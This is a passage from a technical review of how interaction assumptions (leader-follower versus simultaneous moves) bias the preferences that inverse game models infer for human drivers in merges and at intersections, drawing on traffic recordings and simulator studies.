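An outside analyst can make the same mistake as the drivers. If M and T each wrongly believe that the other's weight is 3, each moves 2 metres and leaves a shortfall of 6. An analyst who assumes that they know each other's weights infers a weight of 0.33 for both, a third of the true value, even though the drivers did choose simultaneously. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate the drivers' beliefs as well as their preferences. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) does this by treating each agent as if it were solving its own version of the game.

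### When a wrong belief lowers the leader's cost

Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2026) prove in *When the Correct Model Fails* that a leader with a wrong belief about the follower's response can end up with a lower total cost than one with the right belief. How well a leader does is therefore not a reliable test of its model of the follower.

This result depends on the leader acting several times, so it cannot occur in the worked merge, where M moves only once. If M leads there and wrongly thinks that T's weight is 3, M gains 0.59 metres instead of 2, and its cost rises from 20 to 22.5.

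In one example, a leader and a follower both want to bring a deviation down to zero, and it grows by 70% at each step if neither acts. The leader announces a five-step plan, the follower responds to the whole plan, and the leader makes a new plan after three steps. If the leader knows the follower's true costs, it starts with a push of 4.6. If it wrongly puts the follower's cost of effort at about half the true value, it starts with a push of 2.28 and plans to push slightly the wrong way in the other four steps. The follower responds to this plan by pushing 13.43 in the first step instead of 7.53.

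By the time the leader makes its new plan and pushes in the right direction, the follower has already done the extra work. The leader's total cost is 1390.6, compared with 1493.9 under the true belief. If the leader had to keep its first plan to the end, the true belief would always give the lowest cost.

In feedback play, a wrong belief can also help the leader by committing it to actions it would not otherwise stick to. In a second example, the leader thinks the follower is far keener to act than it really is, so the leader does almost nothing at any step. The follower takes this into account and does more, which lowers the leader's cost from 347.2 to 299.4. A leader with the right belief would also gain if it could commit to doing so little. It cannot, because at each step it chooses what is best from then on, and the follower knows that the leader will do more.

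Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters in which the leader tried to avoid a follower that followed, avoided or ignored it. On average, the leader came closest to the lowest cost when its belief about the follower's preferences was true, and wrong beliefs led to much higher costs. However, wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was following or avoiding the leader, though never when it was ignoring the leader. An engineer who adjusts the weights assumed for human drivers until an automated car achieves its lowest cost may therefore settle on the wrong weights.

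### Leader-follower and simultaneous play compared

The most direct test for the merge problem would simulate both leader-follower and simultaneous-move drivers and analyse each set of paths under both assumptions. None of these experiments does this, and a search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that does, although an older one may exist. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a leader learns a follower's costs over repeated games, but it takes the leader-follower structure as given.

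The worked merge suggests what such a test would find. Suppose the analyst measures how far each car moves with a typical error of 0.2 metres, independent for the two cars. The table shows M's inferred weight, whose true value is 1, and the approximate standard deviation this noise causes in an estimate from a single merge.

| How the drivers chose | Analyst assumes simultaneous moves | Analyst assumes M leads |
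|---|---|---|
| M leads | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| Simultaneous moves | 1.00 ± 0.13 | 2.00 ± 0.38 |

The leader-follower estimates are noisier because they also use the estimate of T's weight. If the measurement error is more than about half a metre and the analyst has only one recorded merge, wrongly assuming simultaneous moves could bring the estimate closer, on average, to a leader's true weight. More merges would reverse this, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias from the wrong assumption. A simulation with few recordings and a lot of noise could therefore make a wrong assumption look harmless.

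The results give the size of the error if drivers behave in a certain way, but no simulation can show whether people behave like any of the models that generated the data. Li, Chiu and colleagues limit their conclusion to players who are in feedback play, and Liu, Niu and colleagues list the lack of recorded human traffic as a limitation. Which row of the table describes human drivers, if either does, depends on how they settle who goes first.

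## How human drivers settle who goes first

Timing is an obvious clue to the order of play. One might expect drivers who choose simultaneously to change speed at about the same moment, and a follower to change speed after the leader. Li, Nie and colleagues measured how often each pattern occurs in nearly 12,000 encounters from six sets of recorded traffic.

### Who changes speed first in recorded traffic

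Three of the sets are drone recordings of German motorways, intersections and roundabouts. Another is an international collection called INTERACTION, and the other two, from Waymo and nuPlan, are meant for developing automated cars. The researchers kept a pair of cars heading for the same piece of road only if at least one driver departed from a constant speed by clearly more than that driver did when no other car was involved. In merges, the two cars also had to reach the shared space within a second of each other. This left 3,296 merges, about 60% of them from Waymo.

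To find when a driver began to adjust, they estimated how fast the car would have gone if it had simply followed its lane and slowed for bends and stop lines. They counted an adjustment as starting when the actual speed first differed from this estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second (about 1 km/h) and stayed that far off for at least 400 milliseconds. They called an encounter concurrent if both drivers began adjusting within 400 milliseconds of each other, sequential if the gap was longer, and one-sided if only one driver adjusted. The table gives their results for merges.

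| Recordings | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Share of sequential merges with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 4% | 87% |
| German motorways | 63 | 44% | 48% | 8% | 97% |
| German intersections | 92 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 81% |
| German roundabouts | 258 | 51% | 45% | 5% | 96% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 6% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 9% | 92% |

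Neither pattern dominates. When the drivers adjusted one after the other, the order was stable in 80% to 100% of cases across all types of encounter. But "stable" means that the order reversed at most once, and a typical encounter lasted 2 to 3.5 seconds, which leaves little time for two reversals.

As in the earlier ramp example, a follower can brake before the leader has done anything. Drivers who choose simultaneously can also act at different times. Each might choose a plan at the start of the ramp, one to speed up at once and the other to brake two seconds later when the gap gets tight. The recording would then show one driver acting first, although neither responded to the other.

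About 64% of the responses that Li, Nie and colleagues detected began within 400 milliseconds of the first driver's adjustment. With the 400-millisecond window, an encounter can look concurrent even if one driver acts and the other reacts a third of a second later, as a leader-follower model describes. But drivers usually need longer than 400 milliseconds to brake for something unexpected, so many of the quick responses may be adjustments that the second driver had already decided on, or reactions by both drivers to a third car.

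The speed threshold can reverse the recorded order. A driver who brakes gently, at 0.3 metres per second squared, takes one second to cross it, while one who brakes ten times as hard takes a tenth of a second. If the hard-braking driver starts 0.4 seconds after the gentle one, they still cross the threshold half a second earlier, and the method records the wrong driver as the first to act.

The response rate of about 41% excludes cases in which the second driver made no detectable change within two seconds. The remaining 59% are drivers who had begun to adjust before the other driver did, not drivers who ignored the other car. The researchers' description of their method suggests that they scored each pair in both directions. If so, a clear case of one driver responding to another would add one response and one driver who was already adjusting, and the rate would be near 50% even if every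 second driver were responding to the first. The rate ranged from 27% in the Waymo recordings to 48% on the German motorways and roundabouts.

Li, Nie and colleagues take concurrent changes as support for simultaneous-move models and stable sequences as support for leader-follower models, though they caution that timing does not establish how drivers decide. For inferring preferences, this overstates the support for both models, because each assumption is compatible with either pattern.

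Their more useful finding for an analyst is that the timing varies considerably between places. Where cars' paths crossed, drivers adjusted concurrently in 34% of encounters at the German roundabouts but in 55% of those in nuPlan. An analyst who chooses an interaction assumption from the type of manoeuvre alone, as in many published models, ignores these differences, which appear even in this crude measure.

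### Two people driving at once

Researchers using traffic recordings cannot choose where the cars start or see how the drivers use their pedals. Earlier simulator studies of merging allowed both, but they scripted one of the cars, so the participant had no other person to negotiate with. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had two people drive in the same merge at once.

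Nine pairs of drivers took part, and no one switched partners. Partners sat in the same room, separated by a curtain and wearing headphones, and watched the road from above on a screen. Two lanes joined at one point. The cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars' speeds but could not yet control them. After leaving the tunnel, each driver could accelerate or brake but not steer. The researchers told the drivers to keep their initial speed of around 10 metres per second but avoid a collision. They also told them that neither car had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed, and a crash led to a 20-second wait.

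The researchers varied which car would be ahead at the merge point if neither driver reacted, with a lead of up to 4 metres, and which car was faster, with a difference of up to 0.8 metres per second. In all 11 combinations, the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. Each pair drove every combination ten times. Of the 990 merges, 28 ended in a crash.

The starting positions and speeds determined most of the outcomes. In five of the combinations, the same car went first every time for all nine pairs, and a sixth had one exception. In another four, one car went first in a large majority of cases. The result was close to even only when the cars were level and equally fast. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra metre of projected lead roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. A speed advantage of 0.8 metres per second cut those odds to about a fifteenth, because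 the faster car usually came out of the tunnel behind the slower one, and the car that was visibly ahead tended to stay ahead.

These results probably overstate how predictable merges are. After a pilot experiment, Siebinga and colleagues left out most of the starting conditions in which they expected neither driver to have a clear advantage, because they wanted cases with more distinct outcomes. Each driver also merged with the same partner 110 times and could have learned that partner's habits.

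In most merges, both drivers acted at the start, one speeding up and the other slowing down. They had evidently formed compatible ideas of who would go first while still in the tunnel, before either could act. Many of these merges might count as concurrent on the timing measure used for the recorded traffic, even though the drivers had already settled the order.

Both the leader-follower and simultaneous-move assumptions fit the experiment's results, as they did in the earlier go-or-yield game. The driver ahead may lead and count on the other to yield, or the drivers may choose simultaneously and share a habit of letting the car ahead go first. The experiment shows that drivers use positions and speeds to coordinate, but not whether the driver who goes first is counting on the other to react.

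The order in which cars pass reveals little about the drivers' preferences unless they start nearly even. Siebinga and colleagues discuss a study of congested motorways that labelled main-road drivers "rude" if they passed before the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. Many of the "rude" drivers may have passed first simply because they were further ahead. To compare drivers' willingness to yield, an analyst needs cases with similar starting positions, which a simulator can guarantee but ordinary traffic cannot.

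The time the pairs took to get off a collision course also depended on the starting positions. The researchers estimate that it took about 1.6 seconds when neither driver had an advantage, and about 0.6 seconds when the speeds were equal and the driver who ended up going first had a 4-metre lead. Drivers therefore negotiate longest in the merges where their preferences can most affect the outcome.

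### Holding the pedal steady

The drivers' speeds rose and fell in straight lines, forming triangles, because drivers held a pedal at one level and then switched quickly to another. Drivers seem to look for a plan that is good enough, keep to it until it no longer is, and then choose again. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise, even approximately or with noise.

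To solve for the weights, an analyst normally assumes that certain conditions hold at every moment of the recording. If drivers reconsider only two or three times in a merge, the recorded motion violates those conditions most of the time, whether the analyst assumes simultaneous moves or a leader. One assumption may then leave smaller errors than the other simply because it fits the straight lines better. The usual cost terms add to the difficulty because, as Siebinga and colleagues point out, a driver who minimised the squared difference between actual and desired speed would produce curves rather than straight lines.

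The evidence is stronger against these smooth costs than against optimisation in general. A driver who disliked every change of pedal position, however small, could hold the pedal steady for seconds and still be minimising a cost. Siebinga and colleagues also accept that drivers may partly optimise when they choose a new plan. An analyst could apply the optimality conditions only at those moments, but would first have to identify the moments in the recording.

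Drivers who stop adjusting once the gap is good enough can look like a leader and a follower. In the worked merge, the cars start 10 metres short of the gap both drivers want. Suppose each driver accepts a shortfall of up to 4 metres, so both stop adjusting once they have together added 6 metres. If M contributes 2 metres and T contributes 4, leaving a shortfall of 4, the recording is the same as if M had led and both drivers had gap weights of 1. If M contributes 4 metres and T contributes 2, T appears to have led. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves would infer that whichever driver happened to contribute more cares twice as much about the gap as the other.

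Some of the simulator pairs shared the adjusting very unevenly. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), a second analysis of the same experiment, describes a pair in which the left driver did most of it and the right driver hardly changed speed. In another pair, both drivers always acted, but the one who was behind tended to do more. A passive driver might care little about the gap, or might care a lot but expect the other driver to act.

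Siebinga and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't involve a game. In their model, each driver plans a comfortable path and predicts where the other car will be from how it is moving. If the estimated chance of a collision rises above a driver's personal limit, that driver makes a new plan. The driver with the lower limit acts sooner, which reduces the risk for both, so the other driver may never reach their limit and then keeps to their original plan. Drivers in the model have no beliefs about what the other driver wants or how they would react to a change of plan. If the other car approaches faster, a driver only updates where they expect it to be.

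With individual limits for the 18 drivers, the model reproduced the uneven pairs. It produced 29 crashes in 990 simulated merges, against 28 in the experiment, and an average gap at the merge point of 4.8 metres, against 4.5. The researchers set ten other parameters by hand and fitted the limits to the same merges they used to judge the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new merges would be. They do not report fitting a game-theoretic model to these merges for comparison. Still, the model shows that an uneven split of the work can arise without leadership or different gap weights.

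It also shows that one merge reveals little about a driver who behaves this way. Whether the driver acts shows only whether the risk exceeded the driver's limit. How hard the driver brakes does not indicate what the limit is, so an analyst who converted the amount of braking into a gap weight would be measuring something other than that limit.

These results come from a simplified task. Participants saw the road from above, which makes speeds easier to judge, and real merges involve steering and usually a right of way. The instruction to keep the initial speed also gave every driver the same goal, which drivers on a real ramp do not share.

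### Does the follower know the leader's plan?

A driver can lead only if the other driver learns what the leader will do in time to respond. In the worked merge, a leading M gains just 2 metres because T will see this and drop back 4 metres. If T cannot see M's move and expects the usual 3.33 metres, T drops back 3.33 metres whatever M does. If M knows this, its best choice is also 3.33 metres, which is the simultaneous-move outcome.

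If M wrongly believes that T can see its plan, M still gains only 2 metres. T drops back 3.33 metres, leaving 4.67 metres of the shortfall. An analyst who correctly assumes that M led, but wrongly assumes that T knew M's plan, infers gap weights of 0.73 for M and 0.71 for T, although both true weights are 1. An analyst who has the roles right can therefore still infer the wrong weights by misjudging what the follower knew.

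Researchers can study the follower's side by programming an automated car and watching how a human driver responds. The planner by Sadigh and colleagues that merges ahead of human drivers treats the person as a follower who makes a best response to the car's actual plan over a short period. It chooses the plan whose expected response suits the car best, and replans at every step. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) first assumes that people extrapolate the car's plan from what it has done so far. It then replaces their extrapolation with the true plan, on the grounds that people can predict a car well enough over such a short time.

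Ten licensed drivers tried the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the car merged in front of the driver to slow them down. In another, it blocked two lanes to make the driver move left or right into the third. In the last, it backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to cross first. The researchers also ran each scenario without the added goal of influencing the driver, so that the car only tried to make progress and avoid collisions.

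All three goals had a clear effect. People drove more slowly, moved to the intended side and crossed first more often than in the comparison runs. But their paths did not match those of a simulated person who followed the planner's model, and Sadigh notes that real users do not act exactly as the model predicts.

The experiment establishes that a car can influence people, but it provides much less evidence about whether they know the car's plan. A driver who predicted nothing would also brake after seeing the car move in front of them. The experiment compared two goals for the car, but telling these explanations apart would require comparing two models of the person. The most informative moments would be just before the car does something its motion so far does not suggest, such as cutting in from a steady course. A driver who knew the plan would already be slowing down, while one who extrapolated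 from the car's motion would not.

Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, object to modeling people as pure followers. Such models assume that people can predict an automated car accurately, which Dai and colleagues consider hardly realistic. They add that the models treat people as fully accommodating, when a real driver may be trying to influence the car.

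Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, asked 24 people in a driving simulator to estimate the chance that an automated car would stop for them. The participants repeatedly turned left at a T-intersection while the car approached on the through road. Each car stopped with a fixed probability of 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75% or 90%, which the participants did not know. Each person met two cars, 15 times each, and gave an estimate before every encounter.

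A participant who stopped earned 2 points if the car stopped too, and nothing if it drove on, because there was then no time left to turn. Turning without stopping earned 1 point either way, so stopping was the better choice only if the car was more likely than not to stop.

Most people's first guess was 50%. On average their estimates moved towards the true value, quickly for the cars that stopped 10% or 90% of the time and more erratically for those in between. The estimates still moved more slowly than the car's record justified, as if people were giving some weight to their first guess. Two people who met the car that stopped 10% of the time kept giving estimates well above 50%.

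The car scored worse because people did not know its strategy. It scored best when it drove on and the person stopped, and lost heavily when neither stopped and it had to brake in an emergency. If people had known its strategy, the car should have stopped just over half the time, because they would then always have stopped. In the experiment, people could not tell 60% from 40% after a few encounters, so they often drove on. As a result, the car that stopped 60% of the time lost points on average and did worse than the cars that stopped 75% or 90% of the time.

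The participants did not always make best responses to what they had seen, either. With cars that rarely stopped, they stopped more often than those cars' record justified, which Karabag and colleagues attribute to a general bias towards stopping. An analyst could easily mistake this for a preference, because the same stop could reflect either unusual caution or a mistaken belief about how often the car stops. Suppose someone stops for the car that stops only 25% of the time. If they knew that figure, a successful stop would have to be worth more than 4 points to them, instead of the 2 on offer, to justify stopping. If they believed the chance was 60%, the 2 points would be enough.

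Sadigh's planner assumes that people know where the car will go in the next few moments, which they can partly see from its motion, whereas the participants at the T-intersection had to learn over repeated encounters how the car tends to behave. A real driver at such a junction could often watch the other car slow down instead of guessing. But a driver deciding whether to pull out before the other car has shown anything must rely on knowing how it tends to behave, and strangers in traffic rarely have 15 encounters in which to learn that. They can know how drivers usually behave at that sort of junction, but most participants seem to have lacked this expectation when they began at 50%.

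Experience can also weaken a leader's influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports an online study and a simulator study with 12 people in which automated cars used an existing game-theoretic method to influence human drivers. The method worked at first but lost its effect over repeated encounters. Online participants learned to ignore the car's moves, while simulator participants learned to anticipate and avoid them. The simulator participants had first practised each route without automated cars until they drove it expertly, so the change probably did not come only from learning to drive the simulator.

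A follower's response slope therefore also depends on what the follower has learned about the leader, although the leader's equation treats the slope as a result of fixed preferences. An analyst who fitted weights separately to the early and late encounters could conclude that the people had become less cautious, when they may only have learned what the car would do.

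## Rival interaction models fitted to the same recordings

Watching drivers has not settled which interaction assumption describes them, but researchers can also fit rival models to the same recordings and compare the results. In a clean comparison, the models share the same cost terms, data and solver, and differ only in how each driver takes the others into account. The analyst refits the weights for each model, because weights fitted under one assumption put the others at a disadvantage. The analyst can then compare how closely each model reproduces the recordings, how well it predicts new ones and which weights it gives. The weights matter most for inferring preferences, but the studies closest to this design do not report them for every model.

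### One right turn, several safety weights

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, use several models of drivers' reasoning to estimate how drivers weigh safety against progress. They point out that different combinations of reasoning model and weights can explain the same observation. Refitting even a single decision with a different model can therefore change the estimated weight.

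In one example, a driver waits to turn right while another car drives through at speed. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning in front of the car would have scored −0.9 and 1. If the drivers chose simultaneously and the weights on safety and progress add up to one, waiting was the better choice as long as safety had a weight of at least 0.39.

A leader would have compared different outcomes. Suppose the other car would have slowed down for a turning car, and turning would then have scored 0.3 for safety and 1 for progress. A leader who knew this and still waited gave up a fairly safe turn, so the safety weight must be at least 0.82. The same wait therefore implies a much stronger concern for safety if the driver was leading.

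Sarkar and colleagues also need a rule for choosing one set of weights from the range that fits. For drivers who choose simultaneously, their rule is to take the weights that give the chosen action the highest score, which in this example puts all the weight on safety. The same rule would give the same answer for a leader, so reporting only these weights would hide the difference between the two ranges.

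Sarkar and colleagues warn that a noisy-choice model can hide wrong weights, because any behaviour that does not fit can be counted as a driver's mistake. In their tests on three sets of recordings, estimating the weights from data improved predictions whichever model of reasoning they used.

### Three versions of one intersection model

Khakpour and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison. They refitted their simultaneous-move feedback game, the fixed-prediction variant and the cooperative variant to recordings of the same 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C., using the same cost items, solver and starting point for the search each time.

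To test predictions, they divided the recordings into ten parts and predicted each part with weights estimated from the other nine. A new driver's weights are unknown, so they gave each vehicle the average weights for its group, such as vehicles turning left at traffic lights. They also gave the models each vehicle's route, initial position and initial speed, but not its final position. The table gives the average error in position, in metres.

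| Variant | Fit to the recordings | Prediction, all vehicles | Prediction, partner nearby | Prediction, no partner nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 1.00 | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Fixed predictions | 1.03 | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 1.05 | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |

For the 521 vehicles that came within 20 metres of another vehicle ahead of them or on a conflicting path, the simultaneous-move variant was more accurate than the fixed-prediction variant by 0.47 metres and than the cooperative variant by 0.42 metres. For the other 298, its advantage was only 0.07 and 0.15 metres, respectively. One would expect this pattern if the variants differed in accuracy because of how they connect the vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers are best described as anticipating each other while pursuing their own aims.

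The overall advantage of a third of a metre is small. It is about 4% of the prediction error, or the distance driven in a tenth of a second at the average speed of the vehicles in a separate test set. Changes to the weights had effects of similar size. Setting two poorly identified weights by hand reduced the error of the simultaneous-move variant from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. In the separate test set of 96 vehicles, giving each vehicle the complete weights of one randomly chosen driver from its group, instead of the group's average, reduced the error by 0.39 metres, although the difference was not statistically significant.

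The ranking also depends on the information the models are given. When Khakpour and colleagues gave them each test vehicle's final position, but not its arrival time, the cooperative variant had the smallest error, at 4.09 metres, compared with 4.33 for the simultaneous-move variant and 4.41 for the fixed-prediction variant. None of these differences was significant. The evidence that drivers were self-interested rather than cooperative therefore comes from predictions made without the final position.

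The game may have an advantage over fixed predictions because its drivers forecast each other's motion correctly, or because they expect others to react to them. Drivers in the fixed-prediction variant do neither. Khakpour and colleagues did not include an open-loop game with simultaneous moves, which would separate the two explanations because its drivers forecast correctly but do not expect reactions.

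Another of their tests suggests that bad forecasts may explain part of the difference. They removed all the cost items through which vehicles affect each other and refitted the model. For vehicles with a partner, this raised the fitting error from 0.88 to 1.03 metres, but it did not significantly worsen predictions for the test vehicles. The test set is small, so interaction may still matter. But if a model in which drivers ignore each other predicts about as well as the game, the fixed-prediction variant may do worse because its drivers react to incorrect forecasts of where other cars will be.

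The comparison with a standard IRL model is less informative about interaction. The game was more accurate than that model by 0.93 metres, nearly three times its advantage over the fixed-prediction variant. But the IRL model also has different cost items and uses one set of weights for all drivers, so attributing the whole 0.93 metres to the interaction assumption would greatly overstate its effect.

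### Why the assumption shows in prediction and hardly in fit

All three variants fit the recordings to within 1.05 metres on average. Each vehicle had up to ten adjustable numbers to fit a single path of about eight seconds, and the model was also given the path's end point and end time during fitting. With this much freedom, the weights can compensate for a wrong interaction assumption, and in the worked merge they compensated for it exactly.

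Averaging the weights removes much of this freedom. When M led merges with partners whose gap weights were 1 and 3, an analyst who assumed simultaneous moves inferred weights of 0.5 and 0.25 for M. With their average, 0.375, the simultaneous game predicts that M will gain 1.58 metres on the first partner and 0.86 metres on the second. The true gains are 2 and 0.59 metres. An analyst who correctly assumes that M leads infers a weight of 1 both times, so averaging leaves the weight unchanged.

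The Washington variants also often produced similar plans. Khakpour and colleagues took the plans from the fixed-prediction variant and checked how much each driver could lower their cost in the game by changing only their own plan. For 58–60% of drivers, the possible reduction was at most 1%, so the two assumptions led to nearly equivalent choices for most vehicles. The difference was probably smaller still during fitting, because the delay in drivers' perception removed most of their influence on each other from the game.

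The paper does not report the weights fitted under the fixed-prediction and cooperative variants, so it does not show how much changing the assumption changed them. The results for vehicles without a nearby partner hint indirectly at a difference. The cooperative variant predicted these vehicles less accurately than the game did, even though they had little opportunity to interact. One possible reason is that the two variants gave them different weights, because the weights are group averages that also include vehicles with partners. But some of these vehicles may also have reacted to others more than 20 metres away.

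### The conflict weight

The weight on avoiding crossing traffic should be especially sensitive to the interaction assumption, but the recordings contain little information about it. Khakpour and colleagues tested nine values of this weight for each of 55 vehicles that had a crossing partner, keeping the other weights fixed and re-solving the game each time. They counted the weight as unidentifiable if neither raising nor lowering it from the fitted value made the fit noticeably worse, which was the case for 71% of the vehicles. The weight on keeping a gap to the car ahead was unidentifiable for only 21% of the 28 vehicles tested.

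The recorded vehicles stayed too far apart for even a large change in the weight of the model's conflict penalty to have much effect on the predicted path. The penalty depends on how far apart two vehicles would be within the next second and a half if they kept their current velocities. It fades quickly beyond 3 metres, but the median predicted distance in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres. At 9 metres, the penalty is only about 1% of its maximum.

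The same weight had a large effect in simulations of tighter conflicts. The researchers created 93 scenarios from 12 recorded pairs of vehicles by shifting one vehicle in each pair so that the two would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. Raising the conflict weight from 10 to 1,000 cut the share of scenarios that ended in a collision from 48% to 12%. It also made the braking gentler, because the vehicles adjusted earlier.

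Differences in the fitted conflict weight are therefore weak evidence about drivers' preferences. For vehicles driving straight through, the median weight was 199 at the intersection without traffic lights and 68 at the intersections with lights. Drivers may have been more careful at the intersection without lights, but Khakpour and colleagues had only 3 to 22 interacting vehicles per group there and treat the comparison as descriptive. A different interaction assumption could also change both numbers.

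The comparison did not include a leader-follower variant, which would have required deciding who leads. The cases contain up to six vehicles, and six vehicles moving one at a time can do so in 720 different orders. The results compare simultaneous moves with fixed forecasts and with cooperation, but do not show whether some drivers were leading others.

### Cut-ins on German motorways

Song compared four models of drivers cutting into tight gaps, all fitted to the same German motorway recordings. In the simplest model, the driver behind has no reason to prefer yielding over carrying on. The other three give this driver a separate payoff for each action, and Song calls such a driver strategic. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted.

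| Model | Driver behind | Fitted numbers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not strategic | 15 | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Enhanced | Strategic | 23 | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Advanced | Strategic | 33 | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Hybrid | Strategic | 36 | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

The enhanced model was slightly more accurate than the base model, but it also uses more information about the traffic. It adds six yes-or-no items, such as whether the gap is tiny, and three combinations of items. Treating the driver behind as strategic cannot explain the improvement, because that driver's response cancels out of the decision to cut in, as noted earlier. The advanced model also adds items describing the previous half second, and Song attributes its higher recall to them.

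None of the models was more accurate than always predicting that the driver would stay in lane, which would have been right 78.5% of the time. Song accepts this because the aim was to detect the rarer cut-ins. The fitting procedure therefore gave cut-ins extra importance and was designed to make the models overestimate how likely they were. This may help a warning system, but the fitted weights partly reflect the procedure rather than the drivers' preferences.

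Some of the published figures are inconsistent. If cut-ins make up 21.5% of the data, a model with the hybrid's precision and recall would have to predict more cut-ins than there are cases in total. The same is true of an older game-theoretic model that Song uses as a benchmark, which has a precision of 4.4% and a recall of 39%. The paper's main claim, an elevenfold improvement in precision over that benchmark, is therefore unreliable.

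Song reports the fitted weights only for the base model, so readers cannot tell whether they changed in the others. Three of the reported weights are exactly 2, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, and might have been larger without that limit. These are the weight on safety when cutting in and the weights on comfort and efficiency when staying in lane.

The safety weight applies to one divided by the time to collision, a value that grows as a collision gets closer. The weight's positive sign therefore means that drivers were more likely to cut in when a collision was closer. Song instead interprets the sign as showing that drivers cut in when they feel safe. The drivers were not necessarily seeking danger, since drivers who have already decided to cut in may move closer to the other car first.

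### Competitive drivers, or leaders?

An influential earlier study estimated how much drivers care about each other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, analysed 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They describe each driver by an angle $\varphi$, which sets how the driver combines their own reward with the other driver's:

$$\text{utility}=\cos(\varphi)\times\text{own reward}+\sin(\varphi)\times\text{other's reward}$$

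At 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weights both rewards equally. At 90° the driver is altruistic and cares only about the other driver's reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver.

Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward function from the recordings with IRL. They then predicted each driver's path for different angles and looked for the angle whose predicted path best matched the real one, updating the estimate as the merge progressed. For these predictions, they assumed simultaneous moves. They also considered a leader-follower game, which they think suits a four-way stop where cars go in order of arrival, but rejected it because it is often unclear who should lead.

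Modeling drivers as egoistic players in a simultaneous game reduced the mean squared error of predictions by about 5% compared with a model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Adding the best constant preference angle for each merge brought the reduction to 18%, and letting the angle change during the merge brought it to 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from the adjustable preference, which can also make up for errors elsewhere in the model, including a wrong interaction assumption.

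Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already on the highway. The worked merge shows how a wrong interaction assumption could produce such a result. Suppose M and T are both egoistic with gap weights of 1, and M leads, so M gains 2 metres, T drops back 4, and 4 metres of the shortfall remain. An analyst who knows the gap weights but assumes simultaneous moves finds M's angle from

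$$\frac{a}{e}=1+\tan\varphi$$

Here $a/e$ is 0.5, so the angle is about −27°, more than halfway from egoistic to competitive. The corresponding calculation for T gives 0°. M therefore looks more competitive than T, although both drivers have the same preferences.

The opposite mistake makes M look more prosocial than M is. If the drivers choose simultaneously but the analyst assumes that M leads, the condition becomes $a/e=\tfrac12+\tan\varphi$. All three distances are 3.33 metres, so the analyst infers an angle of about +27° for M, more than halfway to prosocial.

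The original finding may still be right despite this calculation. Merging drivers may be more competitive, or they may care more about getting ahead because their lane is ending. They may also lead more often. Fitting a leader-follower game to the same merges would show how much of the difference remains.

In one of the merges, the driver on the highway at first left too little room, then dropped back to let the other car in, and closed the gap again afterwards. The estimated angle went from egoistic to more prosocial and back. But a driver with fixed, selfish preferences could do the same. In the earlier go-or-yield game, selfish drivers go if the other waits, but yield once the other is clearly going, because yielding is better for them than a collision. The highway driver may have dropped back simply because it became clearer that the other car was coming.

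*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) had already reported that drivers in the same collection of US highway recordings seemed to care about inconveniencing others. The paper compared cost functions learned by IRL with and without a courtesy term, and found that the term helped reproduce the drivers' behaviour. This comparison changes the cost function but not the interaction assumption. A driver who slows down may be courteous, but may also be a follower making a best response, and a courtesy term could improve the fit in either case.

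### Simultaneous moves against leader and follower

A search found no study of merging or lane changes that fits both a simultaneous-move model and a leader-follower model to the same recordings and reports the weights from each. That comparison would be the most relevant to merging. The closest studies each leave out part of it.

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 models on recordings of 3,913 road users at a busy city intersection. For each turning vehicle, they set up a new game every second that looked five seconds ahead. In the best-fitting model, drivers choose manoeuvres as in a simultaneous-move equilibrium but make errors, and they consider both typical and extreme paths the other cars might take. The rivals include models in which drivers reason only a limited number of steps about each other's choices.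 Because they treat the intersection as a simultaneous game and use a leader-follower game only to illustrate a lane change, the comparison is more informative about how carefully drivers reason than about whether one of them leads.

In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, Kang and Rakha (2020) assumed simultaneous moves when fitting drivers' payoffs. For each set of payoffs they tried, they computed the Nash equilibrium, allowing drivers to choose at random only if no other equilibrium existed. The fitted payoffs therefore suit a simultaneous game, but there is no second set fitted under a different assumption to compare them with.

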